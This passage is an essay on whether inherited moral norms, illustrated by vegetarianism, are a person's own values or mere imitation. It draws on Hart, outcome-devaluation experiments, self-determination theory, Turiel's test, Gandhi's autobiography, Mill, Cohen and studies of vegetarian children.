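# Imitation and internalised value: when an inherited moral norm is a person's own

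## When does an inherited norm count as a person's own value?

A norm is a rule of conduct that people also use to judge what they and others have done. Most people acquire their first moral norms in childhood, from parents, teachers and religious communities, years before they can assess any argument for them. An inherited norm is one that a person keeps because earlier generations passed it on, whatever else may support it. Such a norm may be the person's own ethical value or something she merely copied, and the difference is hard for others to see. The same difficulty arises for any trained disposition, meaning a settled tendency to act that upbringing, instruction, reward or correction has produced.

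Not eating meat is a good running example because people do it for different reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Vegetarianism* lists health, dislike of meat, parents who require the diet, and moral grounds.

Three invented women, Anna, Beth and Carol, grew up in homes where nobody ate meat, and at thirty they still avoid it. Anna says that farms make animals suffer and that she can eat well without adding to that. Beth gives no such reason. When friends ask, she tells them that her family never ate meat and changes the subject. Yet in a shoe shop she puts back the leather boots and looks for canvas ones, though nobody at home ever mentioned leather. Carol is happy to wear leather. Eating meat seems odd to her, as eating a candle would, and she has no opinion about people who eat meat.

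Anna can state a reason for keeping the norm, but this doesn't show whether she would act differently if that reason failed. Suppose a shop starts to sell meat grown from cells, for which no animal lived on a farm or died. If Anna's stated reason governs what she eats, she should stop objecting to this meat, unless she has some further reason. Sensitivity to reasons is the tendency of conduct to change when the facts that support a norm change, and to extend to new cases where those facts hold. Beth's choice of boots is some evidence of this sensitivity. Leather comes from a dead cow, as beef does, and she avoids both without ever having put the thought into words. Anna would show less sensitivity than Beth here if she wore leather shoes despite the reason she gives for not eating meat.

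Motive is what moves a person to act. Anna may believe all the claims about farms and still abstain mainly because eating a steak would upset her mother. A norm has a justification if something makes it worth keeping, even if no one who keeps it knows this. The norm is either justified for all three women or for none of them, because justification concerns the rule and not the person keeping it. If the case against eating meat is sound, Carol's rule is justified even though she has no reason for it.

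The case against eating meat usually starts from how meat is produced. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, it is wrong to cause animals pain while raising them for food when alternatives are readily available, and industrial farming does this, so industrial farming is wrong. A further argument must connect the wrong of producing meat to eating it. Other versions rest on killing or environmental damage rather than pain. Some critics deny that animals have moral status. Others grant that hurting animals is wrong but deny that animals have the kind of mental lives that would make killing them wrong.

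The argument Anna relies on affects what would count as her reason failing. An objection to pain doesn't apply to a hen that lived well and died without distress, but an objection to killing does. Anyone checking her sensitivity to reasons therefore has to find out first which reason to take away.

Imitation means doing what others do because they do it, without understanding or sharing their reason. An internalised value is a norm that a person accepts as her own and follows for reasons she would endorse. Much of moral life lies between the two, including Aristotle's habituation, in which a learner acquires a trait by repeatedly acting as someone who has it would.

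### Shared habits and social rules

In everyday use, a "habit" is whatever somebody usually does. In its technical sense, it is a psychological process behind an action. *There Are No Habitual Actions*, from the course Philosophical Issues in Behavioural Science, distinguishes the two senses, and much confusion comes from switching between them. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart mostly used the everyday sense in *Sovereign and Subject*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961). He was arguing against the theory that law consists of the orders of a sovereign whom people habitually obey, and he challenged it by asking how a group's habit differs from a group's rule.

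Hart compares a group that goes to the cinema on Saturday nights with a group whose men take off their hats when they enter a church. An observer who recorded only behaviour would find a regularity in both, but Hart found three differences. The first group need not criticise a member who stays at home on a Saturday, while a man who keeps his hat on in church meets criticism or pressure. People also regard his lapse as a good reason for the criticism, and usually he does too. Third, at least some members must see the behaviour as a standard for the whole group, which Hart called the internal aspect of rules. Chess players, for example, all move the queen in the same way, but they also have views about how anyone ought to move it. Hart added that this has little to do with feelings of compulsion, since a person can accept a rule without them. People show their acceptance by criticising others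 and themselves, and by using words such as "ought" and "wrong".

A household that never buys meat the way other households never buy aubergines has a habit in this sense. If the family rebukes an uncle for his ham sandwich at a picnic, and he apologises, the household has a rule. Carol, who would not reproach herself or anyone else for eating ham, has inherited the habit without the rule. Beth has probably inherited the rule, if she thinks in the shoe shop that she ought not to buy the boots. One person can also have both a habit and a rule. Hart remarks that Englishmen literally acquire the habit of driving on the left, which is also the law.

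Hart's "internal aspect", though, does not require internalised value. Shapiro, in *What Is the Internal Point of View?* (2006), shows that for Hart, a person accepts a rule if they are disposed, for any reason, to follow it and to judge conduct by it. The possible reasons Hart lists include long-term self-interest, "an unreflecting inherited or traditional attitude" and the mere wish to do as others do. On Shapiro's reading, a judge can accept the law and apply it simply to collect a salary. A person can even accept a rule while feeling that it is morally objectionable.

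A woman who scolds her cousins for eating chicken, and has never wondered what is wrong with it, passes Hart's test. Her norm is a real rule, but she may still be following it by imitation. For Hart's account of law, it was enough that people accept the rule. To find out whether the value is her own, one has to look at why she accepts it.

### Spoiling the reward

Experimental psychologists study a question close to this one in rats, using a three-step procedure called outcome devaluation. Adams and Dickinson published the first report of the effect in 1981.

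1. Train the response. A hungry rat learns to press a lever for sucrose pellets.
2. Spoil the reward. After the lever training, the experimenter lets the rat eat the pellets and then injects lithium chloride, which makes it ill. After several such pairings the rat eats far fewer pellets. Rats in a comparison group do not learn to connect the pellets with illness.
3. Return the rat to the lever, and deliver no pellets at all.

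A rat that now presses less than the comparison rats was pressing in order to get sucrose, and psychologists call its behaviour goal-directed. A rat that presses as much as ever, for food it would no longer eat, has a habit in the technical sense, meaning that a familiar cue sets off the response even after the outcome has lost its value. The dispenser is empty in the last step because, if pellets arrived, the rat could learn on the spot that the lever now leads to something nasty, and the experimenter could not tell what had been guiding it before. According to Nelson and Killcross (2006), in *Amphetamine Exposure Enhances Habit Formation*, rats at first respond to a change in the value of the reward, but habit takes over after more extended training.

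In the moral version of the test, whatever fact gives the norm its point takes the place of the pellet, and upbringing takes the place of training. Spoiling the pellet corresponds to removing that fact, as cell-grown meat removes the farm and the slaughterhouse. The test is whether Anna still abstains. It should take place before other vegetarians have told her what they think of cell-grown meat, because otherwise she may be copying their answer. The dispenser stays empty for much the same reason.

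*Fractionating the all-or-nothing definition of goal-directed and habitual decision-making* describes devaluation alongside a related procedure, contingency degradation, which breaks the link between the response and the reward but leaves the reward's value unchanged. The counterpart would be for Anna to learn that the local shop orders the same number of chickens whatever she buys. If she abstains in order to spare chickens, she would no longer have that reason to abstain. But if she abstains because she wants no part in the killing, her reason would still hold, and continuing to abstain would not be a sign of habit.

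The moral test is harder to interpret than the lever test because people often have several reasons for one norm, so removing one may leave the others. After thirty years without meat, flesh of any kind may also disgust Anna, even when she judges that there is nothing wrong with it. So it helps to ask what she would think of a friend who ate the cell-grown meat, as well as whether she would eat it herself. *Fractionating the all-or-nothing definition* also criticises the concept of habit, which researchers commonly define only as the loss of goal-directed control. Under that definition, a failed test indicates that the behaviour is not goal-directed, but not what is guiding it.

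Speed and lack of thought don't prove much either. *Exploring the relationship between actions, habits, and automaticity in an action sequence task* (2019) reports on rats that practised a sequence of actions for either 20 or 60 days. When the experimenters devalued the reward, both groups remained equally goal-directed on a global measure, although the groups differed in how devaluation affected the time they took to start and finish the sequence. Automatic behaviour can therefore stay under the control of its goal. Anna can walk past the meat counter without a thought and still have an excellent reason to do so.

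Devaluation also tests only half of sensitivity to reasons, namely whether a response stops when the value behind it is removed. The other half is whether conduct extends to new cases where the same reason applies, as when Beth refused the leather boots although nobody had trained her to. Her refusal is evidence of this sensitivity only if she made the extension herself, and it would not be if her parents had banned leather along with beef.

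### Degrees of ownership

The psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan built self-determination theory largely around how a person experiences living under a rule, which Hart's distinction and the lever do little to explain. Deci and Ryan (2008) separate autonomous motivation, in which a person acts with a full sense of volition, from controlled motivation, in which she acts under pressure that she perceives as external. They hold that the kind of motivation generally matters more than the amount, which earlier theories mainly focused on. Ryan and Deci (2000), in *Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivations*, argue that an action a person does not do for its own sake can still be more or less her own. Stanford's *Regulatory Styles*, a course page for teachers, arranges six styles in order, from no regulation to intrinsic motivation, in which a person acts out of interest or enjoyment. The middle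 four bear on inherited norms.

External regulation is the least autonomous type. A boy avoids sausages because his father would stop his pocket money, but he eats them at a friend's house. With introjected regulation, the pressure comes from within. A student living alone avoids meat because she would feel ashamed if she ate it, though she has never decided that she agrees with the rule. Regulation is identified when a person endorses the point of the rule. A man thinks it important to spare animals, so he refuses meat even when he would enjoy it. Regulation becomes integrated when that conviction fits with the rest of what he cares about, including how he treats his dog, votes on farm policy and spends his money.

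Deci, Eghrari and colleagues (1994), in *Facilitating Internalization*, treat introjection and integration as two different processes of internalisation. A person introjects a rule when she takes it in without accepting it as her own, and integrates it when she makes it part of her sense of who she is. Psychologists thus count the ashamed student as having internalised something, though not yet a value in the narrower sense, which begins about where identification does. Deci, Ryan and Williams (1996) describe a similar student who works hard without obvious coercion, but does so dutifully and without any feeling of ownership. The absence of outside pressure is therefore weak evidence that a norm is one's own.

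Carol hardly appears on this scale. She needs no regulating, because she does not want the stuff.

The scale ranks people by ownership, regardless of whether their reasons are good or even moral. A man who has made vegetarianism his own because of his blood pressure can rank as high as one who has done so out of concern for pigs. Researchers also usually place people on the scale by asking them to rate statements of the form "I do this because...", and Beth would probably do badly on such a questionnaire. This method treats the stated reason as the motive, but Anna's case showed that the two can differ.

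### Wrong even without a rule?

A norm can be a person's own without being a moral norm for her. *The Moral/Conventional Distinction*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes in detail a test that the psychologist Elliot Turiel began to develop in the 1970s for telling moral norms from conventional ones. The experimenter tells a participant a short story about a transgression, such as one child pushing another off a swing or a child wearing pyjamas to school, and asks whether the act was wrong and why. The experimenter also asks whether it would still be wrong if the school had no rule against it, if the head teacher allowed it, or if it happened in another country or at another time. Turiel classes the participant's judgement as moral if she thinks the act would be wrong whatever the authorities permit, and wrong elsewhere too. He classes it as conventional if she thinks the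 act would be acceptable if the rules changed, and is acceptable elsewhere.

Most children distinguished moral rules from conventional ones by their fourth birthday. They usually explained the moral cases by harm to the victim and the conventional ones by expectations, orders or the threat of punishment. This counted heavily against Jean Piaget and Lawrence Kohlberg, who had held that young children see all rules alike, as things adults impose. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Moral Development* also describes children as able to disagree with authorities and prevailing norms. So a four-year-old vegetarian may well have inherited her rule without believing that her parents could cancel it. One could test this by asking her whether it would be fine to eat the chicken if her mother said it was.

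A vegetarian child may not treat her rule as clearly moral or clearly conventional. Nucci and Turiel found in 1993 that orthodox Jewish children thought no authority could make it acceptable to break various religious rules, yet did not think the rules applied to everyone. The vegetarian child could easily think that nobody can excuse her from her rule, but that her neighbours do nothing wrong by eating meat. Later studies that asked about slavery, whipping and other adult wrongs instead of playground ones also found answers that didn't fit Turiel's pattern, and researchers still dispute how to interpret them.

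Food norms have also been a problem for the test. In 1987 Shweder, Mahapatra and Miller asked residents of the Indian temple city of Bhubaneswar about a son who eats chicken the day after his father's death and a widow who regularly eats fish. The residents judged both to be serious moral transgressions, while participants in Chicago saw nothing wrong. Shweder and his colleagues concluded that morality in some cultures extends far beyond harm, injustice and rights. Turiel and his colleagues replied that the Indian participants did see harm, because they believed that eating the chicken would keep the father's soul from salvation and that eating fish might lead the widow to offend her husband's spirit. If that reply is right, we can tell what a food norm is about only if we know what the people who keep it believe will happen when it is broken.

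Passing the test makes a judgement moral as opposed to non-moral, but it doesn't make the judgement true. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, researchers in this field have sometimes written as though a moral judgement must also be true. A child who insists that eating meat would be wrong even if everybody allowed it has made a moral judgement, but the child may be mistaken.

### Where a norm came from

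Someone may tell Anna that she only thinks eating meat is wrong because her parents did. This may be true, but using it to argue that eating meat is acceptable commits the genetic fallacy, which *Genetic Fallacy* (2018) defines as arguing for a conclusion from origin alone. It is also fallacious to argue that a norm is sound just because it has a long and honourable history. In *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?*, Klement (2002) gives the case of a politician who takes a position on gun control because a study showed that she could not win otherwise. Her motive does not determine whether the position is right.

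Klement also argues that a belief's origin is sometimes relevant to whether it is true. If a reliable process produced the belief, as when someone with good eyesight sees a cat on a mat in daylight, that is a reason to think it true. An unreliable origin is a much weaker reason to think a belief false. A magic eight-ball answers yes-or-no questions correctly about half the time, so discovering that a belief came from one may show that the believer has no good grounds for it, but not that it is false. That would require a process that is wrong more often than not. *Why the Genetic Fallacy Is Not a Fallacy* (2021), on the Blog of the APA, makes a stronger claim about religion: if people believe in gods because their minds are biased towards detecting agents where there are none, this explanation makes the belief less plausible. Part of this disagreement disappears once one distinguishes losing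 a reason to believe something from gaining a reason to disbelieve it.

Children in meat-eating homes come to think eating meat is acceptable by much the same process that taught Anna that it isn't. If the argument from upbringing discredits her view, it also discredits theirs, and it leaves the arguments about pain and killing unaffected.

A similar mistake is possible about ownership. The fact that Anna got the rule from her parents may affect moral worth, the credit she deserves for keeping it, but it does not show that the rule is still theirs and not hers. Most people learned not to hit others in the same way and at about the same age, and few would say that rule is not their own.

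## Gandhi: from family custom to a vow to a conviction

Mohandas Gandhi, who later led India's movement for independence from Britain, had avoided meat for four different reasons by about the age of twenty. The reasons came one after another, so they are easier to tell apart than Anna's, which she may hold all at once. The main evidence is Gandhi's *Autobiography*, which he wrote in the 1920s, nearly forty years after he first went to London. By then he was famous both as a vegetarian and as a man who prized truth. The long conversations in the book can't be word for word, and he may have remembered a gradual change of mind as a sudden one. But he had little reason to make up the details that were awkward for a vegetarian, such as his plan to eat meat once his parents were dead.

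The Gandhis were Vaishnavas, Hindus who worship Vishnu, and they lived in Gujarat in western India, where Jainism was also strong. In a passage reprinted in *Diet and Diet Reform* (1949), Gandhi wrote that the Jains and Vaishnavas of Gujarat abhorred meat more strongly than people anywhere else in India or abroad. As a schoolboy he had never seen meat, and he kept the rule against eating it because his family did.

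A friend talked Gandhi out of his family's vegetarianism. The friend said that the English could rule India because they ate meat, and that meat would make Gandhi strong and brave too. This persuaded Gandhi, a timid boy who slept with a light on for fear of ghosts and thieves. He came to believe that if the whole country ate meat, it could throw the English out. In *A Tragedy (Continued)*, a chapter of his autobiography, he describes the first meal, eaten in secret by a river. The goat meat was as tough as leather and made him sick. That night he kept dreaming that a live goat was bleating inside him. He woke full of remorse, then cheered himself up by remembering that eating meat was a duty. The friend arranged better cooking and a proper dining hall, and Gandhi came to enjoy the meals and stopped pitying the goats. He ate perhaps half a dozen of them over about a year.

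Gandhi's upbringing had evidently given him more than a routine, since as a boy he had some feeling for the goat, whereas Carol only finds meat odd. But he had no argument to support that feeling, and a bad argument for eating meat, together with good cooking, was enough to overcome it.

Gandhi stopped eating meat because he did not want to lie to his parents. After a secret feast he couldn't eat dinner, so he told his mother that his digestion was bad. He decided that deceiving his parents was worse than not eating meat, and that he would abstain for as long as they lived and eat meat openly afterwards. He still thought India needed meat. Honesty already mattered a great deal to him, largely because he had read a play called *Harishchandra*, according to Literature of Colonial South Asia, a digital archive. He was now keeping his parents' rule again, but for a reason unrelated to theirs.

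### The vow and the book

In 1888 a family adviser proposed that Gandhi study law in England. His mother had heard that young men there took to meat and drink, and she would not agree. A Jain monk whom the family trusted settled the matter by having Gandhi swear not to touch wine, women or meat. Gandhi made the vow because he was desperate to go and needed her permission, but that doesn't explain why he kept it in London, where she could not have found out if he broke it.

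The vow was hard to keep. A fellow passenger assured Gandhi that nobody could live in England without meat, and Gandhi answered that he would then go back to India. In his first lodgings he ate porridge at breakfast and went hungry at lunch and dinner. The friend he was staying with argued with him daily, asking what value there was in a promise to an illiterate mother who knew nothing of conditions in England. The friend said that no court would recognise the promise, and pointed out that Gandhi admitted he had eaten meat and liked it. One day the friend tried reading aloud from Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism. Gandhi said that the book was beyond him and replied, "I admit it is necessary to eat meat. But I cannot break my vow."

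Anybody who watched Gandhi's meals during this time would have taken him for a devoted vegetarian, but he wished that every Indian would eat meat and looked forward to doing so himself one day.

Gandhi was not imitating anyone here, since he knew why he was abstaining and went hungry for it. But the value he had made his own was keeping promises, and abstaining from meat was only the content of this promise. If his mother had made him swear off potatoes instead, he would presumably have given those up. So whether a norm is a person's own can depend on whether we mean the rule he is keeping or his reason for keeping it.

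His landlady had told him that London had vegetarian restaurants, and he walked ten or twelve miles a day looking for one, filling up on bread in cheap restaurants on the way. He finally found one in Farringdon Street. By the door he bought Henry Salt's *A Plea for Vegetarianism* for a shilling, then ate his first hearty meal since arriving in England. He read the book from cover to cover and counted himself a vegetarian "by choice" from then on.

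Salt, an English writer who had given up a teaching post at Eton, argued that people can live well without meat and so have no excuse for the cruelty of slaughter. Gandhi does not say which part of the book persuaded him. The first claim would have mattered, because until then he had believed his friends that meat was necessary, and someone who believes that is unlikely to be moved by the suffering of goats. In *Experiments in Dietetics*, another chapter of the autobiography, he sums up what vegetarian writers had taught him. They held that human superiority over animals is a reason to protect them, not prey on them. They also held that the human body is made for eating fruit, that spices are unhealthy and that a vegetarian diet is the cheapest. He writes that all of this affected him, but that his experiments with food in London were about economy and hygiene, and that he considered the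 religious side only later, in South Africa. The belief that eating animals is wrong was therefore one part of his new conviction, and perhaps not the largest part at first.

| Reason for avoiding meat | When it held him | What would have ended it | What he wanted others to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family custom | Until the first secret meal | The argument about strength, which did end it | No view that he reports |
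| Honesty towards his parents | After about a year of secret meals | Their deaths, by his own plan | Eat meat |
| The vow | From 1888 | Perhaps his mother releasing him from it | Eat meat |
| Conviction | After he read Salt | Presumably, proof that people need meat or that killing animals for food is no wrong | Give up meat |

After reading Salt, Gandhi ate as he had before, but he now wanted other people to give up meat too. His vow can't explain this, since a vow binds only the person who takes it. He joined the Vegetarian Society, was soon on its executive committee, and founded a vegetarian club in Bayswater that lasted a few months. An old friend, worried that he was becoming a crank, took him to dinner at the grand Holborn Restaurant and sent him out for asking the waiter whether the soup was vegetable soup. Before he left England, Gandhi invited his vegetarian friends to the same restaurant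 and had the manager serve a meal without meat. This eagerness to convert others is better evidence of a change than his own abstinence, which had begun years earlier. But it doesn't prove that he was thinking of the animals, since a man who believed only that vegetables were cheap and healthy could also have founded the club.

Both his parents were dead by the time he returned to India in 1891. As a boy he had planned to start eating meat once they died, but he did not. By then, however, he had both the vow and the conviction, and either would have been enough to stop him.

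### Eggs

In London Gandhi tried one diet after another. He gave up starch for a time, then lived on bread and fruit, and then, for less than a fortnight, on cheese, milk and eggs. A reformer who recommended food without starch had argued that eggs were not meat, because taking them injured no living creature. Gandhi accepted this at first, but gave up eggs when he reflected that his mother counted them as meat. This was a nuisance, because even vegetarian restaurants put eggs in many puddings and cakes, and he had to ask about each one.

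Gandhi had come across three definitions of meat in England. The first counted only the flesh of birds and beasts, so a vegetarian could eat fish and eggs. The second covered the flesh of every living creature, which ruled out fish but still allowed eggs. The third added everything that animals produce, which ruled out eggs and milk too. His mother's definition seems to have matched none of them. It included eggs but apparently not milk or cheese, since he reproached himself over the diet of cheese, milk and eggs only for the eggs. Someone who started from injury to animals would be unlikely to rule out eggs but allow milk.

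He followed her definition because of his view of promises, not out of concern for hens. He thought, sensibly, that a pledge means what the person who administered it honestly took it to mean, and that where two readings are possible, the weaker party's should win. Otherwise people will twist their pledges to suit themselves.

The episode resembles the lever experiments because the reformer removed one reason for abstaining, injury to living creatures, and left the other, the vow. Once Gandhi was persuaded that eating eggs caused no such injury, he ate them, so he had not been avoiding them out of mere habit or disgust. He had not abandoned the vow, but had reinterpreted it to fit what he now took to be the point of avoiding meat. He stopped eating eggs when he decided that he had no right to reinterpret the vow. He doesn't say that he had found any injury to a living creature after all,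 so he gave up eggs because of the vow.

Gandhi's decision to give up eggs in obedience to his mother does not show that the vow had been his only real reason for avoiding meat. If eating eggs harms no animal, a belief that it is wrong to harm animals allows a person to eat eggs but doesn't require it, so Gandhi could obey his mother without going against anything he had learned from Salt. The vow and the new belief both ruled out meat, but only the vow ruled out eggs. A harder test would be a food that the vow allowed and the belief ruled out. Milk came close, since some of the vegetarian writers had given it up along with eggs on ethical grounds. Gandhi doesn't report following them while he was in London, which is some evidence that his concern for animals did not yet reach much further than his promise did.

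### Examining what one has inherited

John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) contains the best-known case against leaving inherited rules unexamined. In the second chapter, Mill argues that even a true opinion becomes dead dogma if nobody disputes it. People repeat it without knowing what supports it, and they give it up at the first plausible argument against it. Mill adds that someone who knows only his own side doesn't know even that well, and needs to hear the other side from people who believe it. The third chapter applies the same thought to conduct. Mill says that a person who acts from custom makes no choice, and that judgement, like a muscle, weakens without use. A person who lets others choose his way of life needs only the "ape-like" faculty of imitation.

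Mill thought the young should learn what earlier people found out, then interpret it for themselves as adults. He didn't think customs were usually bad, but he objected that following even a good custom merely because it is the custom does nothing to develop the person who follows it.

The schoolboy Gandhi illustrates Mill's point well. He had a rule but no argument for it, and he gave it up under the influence of a friend who could run fast and wasn't afraid of snakes. By the time he reached Farringdon Street, he had done most of what Mill asks for. He had believed the opposite of his parents' view for years, and had lived with people who defended that opposite view affectionately and at length. But the friends he describes argued that meat was necessary for strength, health and getting on in English society. None of them argued that killing animals is acceptable because animals don't matter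 morally, so he had heard only one side on that point.

The vow fits Mill's account less well. When the friend in Richmond attacked it, Gandhi said that he couldn't argue about it and asked to be given up as foolish or obstinate. By Mill's standard, his belief in keeping promises was as unexamined as his family's rule about meat had been. If Mill were right, it should have given way just as easily, but it survived weeks of hunger and daily argument. Evidently, people can hold some values very firmly without being able to defend them.

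In *Going Veg*, the philosopher Simone Pollo (2017) sets a standard for vegetarians. Pollo calls a diet reflective if the person has actively and consciously chosen it. A diet received from her parents can qualify, but at some point she must review it, weigh the reasons in its favour and critically endorse it. For the vegetarianism to be moral as well, moral reasons must outweigh others such as health and taste, and they must include the suffering and lives of animals. Concern for the environment alone is not enough. Pollo uses "vegetarian" broadly, to include people who eat free-range meat but refuse meat from factory farms.

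When Gandhi abstained from meat only because of his vow, he failed this test. His reason was moral, but it was about his mother. After he read Salt, his diet was certainly reflective. Whether it was also moral in Pollo's sense depends on how much animals mattered to him compared with health and economy, which is hard to determine from his own account of the London years.

Pollo doesn't think the endorsement has to take the form of a duty. Suppose a guest arrives unexpectedly at a dinner where the host has cooked ten steaks for ten people, and everyone offers the newcomer a tenth of theirs. No extra animal has died for the guest, but many vegetarians would still refuse, saying that eating meat is not part of how they live. Pollo sees this refusal as a way of respecting one's own identity. But he points out that people mostly receive their food habits passively, through upbringing, and that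 these habits become part of who they are. Carol could refuse the steak in the same words. Only the critical review separates her from the vegetarian Pollo has in mind, so it matters whether such a review can be independent of the upbringing it is supposed to examine.

### Beliefs owed to upbringing

There are grounds to doubt that Gandhi's conviction was his own, since he may simply have endorsed what his upbringing had disposed him to endorse. His family had spent eighteen years giving him the feelings that a book like Salt's appeals to. He came across the book because his vow sent him looking for the restaurant that sold it. He read it after weeks of going hungry for his mother's sake, when he must have been glad to learn that he had been right to do so. An English law student who ate meat would probably have walked past the restaurant.

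Mill had noticed the general problem in religion. He remarked that the causes that make a man a Churchman in London would have made him a Buddhist or a Confucian in Peking. The political philosopher G. A. Cohen turned the problem into an argument in "Paradoxes of Conviction", a chapter of his 2000 book. Cohen was a radical egalitarian who had grown up in a working-class Jewish part of Montreal. He believed that an upper-middle-class childhood in the same city might have given him milder views that were just as well supported. Martijn Boot quotes the argument in an essay of the same title, *Paradoxes of Conviction*. It runs roughly as follows.

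1. It is not rational to believe one thing rather than a rival when you know that you lack good reason to prefer it.
2. You lack good reason if you can't justifiably believe that your grounds are better than the grounds other people have for the rival.
3. Many people who hold a belief from their upbringing can easily be brought to see that they hold it because of that upbringing, and not because their grounds are better.
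4. Those beliefs are therefore irrational.

Cohen does not conclude that the beliefs are false, so his argument does not commit the genetic fallacy. He was unsure that the argument worked, and he invited others to find the mistake. He also found that it applied to his own education. *Irrelevant Influences* (Vavova 2016) recounts that Cohen chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate study in 1961. Philosophers of his generation who studied at Oxford tended to accept a distinction between analytic truths, which hold by virtue of meaning alone, and synthetic ones, while those who studied at Harvard tended to reject it. Both groups knew the same arguments. Cohen accepted the distinction, and it disturbed him that he might do so because of where he had studied.

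Boot attacks the third premise. Cohen had read the Harvard case against the distinction, studied it carefully and judged it wrong. Oxford may have started the belief, but Cohen's own assessment of the arguments sustained it, and Boot thinks the rationality of a belief depends on what sustains it now. Gandhi could reply in the same way, since his upbringing brought him to the book but, by his own account, he stayed a vegetarian because of the arguments. Boot doesn't claim that this removes the whole difficulty. He accepts that upbringing also shapes how people reflect, and he thinks it irrational to hold an inherited belief of this kind without any doubt. A reviewer in New Left Review also found Cohen's charge strained, since few people will call their beliefs irrational merely because some case they haven't yet heard might be just as strong.

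Cohen's attachment to his upbringing rested on gratitude as well as argument. He wrote a rigorous defence of Karl Marx's theory of history, and the British Academy's memoir of him quotes his remark that the work reflected gratitude to his parents, his school and the political community that raised him. Gandhi similarly blessed the day he took the vow. Such gratitude can lead a person to examine a belief more carefully, or to stop examining it too soon.

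The philosopher Roger White (2010), in *You just believe that because*, begins with a more ordinary belief. He thinks a friend's new baby is a boy because he remembers that its name is Owen. The memory helps cause his belief and is also a good reason for it. "My parents taught me so" often explains a belief without supporting it in this way. According to Vavova, White concludes that learning about such a cause gives no new reason for doubt. When it seems to, the reason comes from something else, such as the discovery that other intelligent people disagree. If White is right, Gandhi should have been troubled because his well-read friend in Richmond thought him wrong, a reason for doubt he would have had wherever he had grown up.

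Vavova thinks the cause of a belief can matter in its own right, because it is sometimes evidence of error. If you learn that a hypnotist made you believe Portland is the capital of Maine, you should become less sure of it, even though the hypnotist is not evidence about Maine. Some influences of this kind are harmless and others are damaging, so each case has to be examined individually.

Two facts suggest that Gandhi's upbringing alone did not determine his vegetarianism. He and one of his brothers, raised in the same home, both ate meat when a friend argued for it. And vegetarianism was still new in England, so most of the English vegetarians he met had presumably grown up eating meat and had reached the same conclusion without a Vaishnava childhood or a vow. But Gandhi was easily persuaded about food. Within a few years he had accepted that meat would free India, that tea and coffee were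 harmful, and that eggs were not meat. A person so easily persuaded has less reason to trust his own agreement.

Even if Cohen's argument succeeds, it shows only that Gandhi was irrational to hold his belief. It would not make the belief his mother's. She had asked him to keep a promise, but it was his own idea to persuade people in Bayswater.

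## Children raised vegetarian and children who chose it

Gandhi grew up vegetarian and later chose to be one, so we cannot tell from his life what he would have chosen without the upbringing. Psychologists have tried to separate the two influences by comparing groups of children. Family vegetarians were vegetarian as children along with at least one family member. Independent vegetarians chose vegetarianism as children in families that ate meat. If family vegetarians are only copying their parents, we would expect them to care less about animals than independent vegetarians do.

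Hussar and Harris's *Children Who Choose Not to Eat Meat* (2010) reports interviews with 48 American children aged 6 to 10. Sixteen were independent vegetarians, sixteen were family vegetarians, and sixteen ate meat, as their families did. The interviewer talked with each child about food until the child named a meat he or she did not eat, then asked why not. The interviewer did not suggest any reasons, to avoid giving the children new ideas.

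All 16 independent vegetarians mentioned the death or suffering of animals, and so did 7 of the family vegetarians. The meat-eaters talked only about taste and health. Five family vegetarians referred to what their families did, and one child said, "If my parents weren't vegetarian, I wouldn't be vegetarian either." We can learn from this how the child became vegetarian, but not whether the child has since found a reason to stay vegetarian.

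The independent vegetarians had also relied on other people. After the interviews, they said they had never seen how farmers raise and slaughter animals but had heard about it from others, particularly other children.

The children also judged twelve acts shown on picture cards. They thought it very bad to steal a quarter from a classmate, less bad to eat salad with one's fingers, and fine to colour a drawing with a purple crayon. Three of the cards showed a child eating meat, such as a roast beef sandwich. All three groups thought this was as acceptable as using the purple crayon, even when they imagined a school with no rules. By the usual test for telling moral rules from conventions, even the independent vegetarians did not think it morally wrong for other people to eat meat.

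This tolerance is puzzling in a child who has just said that she avoids meat because animals suffer, since the cow suffered just as much for the sandwich on the card. The independent vegetarians may have been reluctant to condemn their own parents, but that would not explain why the family vegetarians, who had less reason to hold back, were just as tolerant. Hussar and Harris suspected that the children's judgments depended on whether the person eating the meat had made a commitment not to.

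A second study tested this idea with 55 children, 24 of whom had taken part in the first. Each child judged four people eating various kinds of meat: someone who had given up meat for moral reasons, someone who had given it up for personal reasons, someone who had made no commitment, and themselves. Children raised vegetarian, children who had chosen to be vegetarian, and meat-eaters all thought it very bad for the moral vegetarian to eat meat, bad for the personal vegetarian, and fine for the person who had made no commitment. Both groups of vegetarian children thought it would be very bad to eat meat themselves, while the meat-eaters thought it would be fine.

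Hussar and Harris suggest that some acts are morally wrong for everyone, and others only for a person who has made a moral commitment to avoid them. Gandhi's vow was such a commitment, since it bound nobody else. But the children's reason for their commitment was supposed to be animal suffering, which is a reason for other people too. The children may have felt that it was not their place to judge others. Similarly, many adults who care about the poor give to charity without condemning people who don't.

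Family vegetarians judged themselves more harshly for eating meat than they judged the moral vegetarian for doing the same. Independent vegetarians judged both about equally. Hussar and Harris think the family vegetarians may have expected their families to disapprove. If so, part of what keeps them from eating meat resembles the shame of the student who follows a rule she has never decided to accept. The difference is some evidence that the norm works differently in the two groups, but it comes from only 36 vegetarian children.

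### A larger comparison

Wilks, Sacchi and colleagues (2026) compared many more people in *Choosing Not to Eat Meat*. They were interested in extraordinary altruists, such as people who give a kidney to a stranger. A child can't donate a kidney, but she can give up a food she likes for the sake of animals while her family goes on eating it. Wilks and colleagues therefore expected independent vegetarians to differ from both family vegetarians and meat-eaters.

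They measured six traits. Two were disgust sensitivity and a combined score for empathy and compassion. Another was speciesism, the tendency to give beings more or less moral weight because of their species. They also measured social dominance orientation, which is a preference for some groups ranking above others, and the ability to recognise fear in photographs of faces. The last was cognitive reflection, the habit of checking an answer that comes too easily. One question asks what place you are in if you overtake the runner in second place. (The answer is second.)

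In the first study, 385 American adults answered questions about themselves and recalled what they had eaten as children. There were 111 independent vegetarians, who had given up meat before the age of ten and kept to it for at least three months, 97 family vegetarians and 177 people who had eaten meat. The second study tested 236 children aged 8 to 11 over video calls, of whom 64 were independent vegetarians, 88 were family vegetarians and 84 ate meat. The vegetarians in both studies gave these main reasons for their diet:

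| Main reason | Adults, independent | Adults, family | Children, independent | Children, family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 92 | 27 | 36 | 39 |
| Social | 0 | 62 | 4 | 27 |
| Convenience | 12 | 3 | 14 | 4 |
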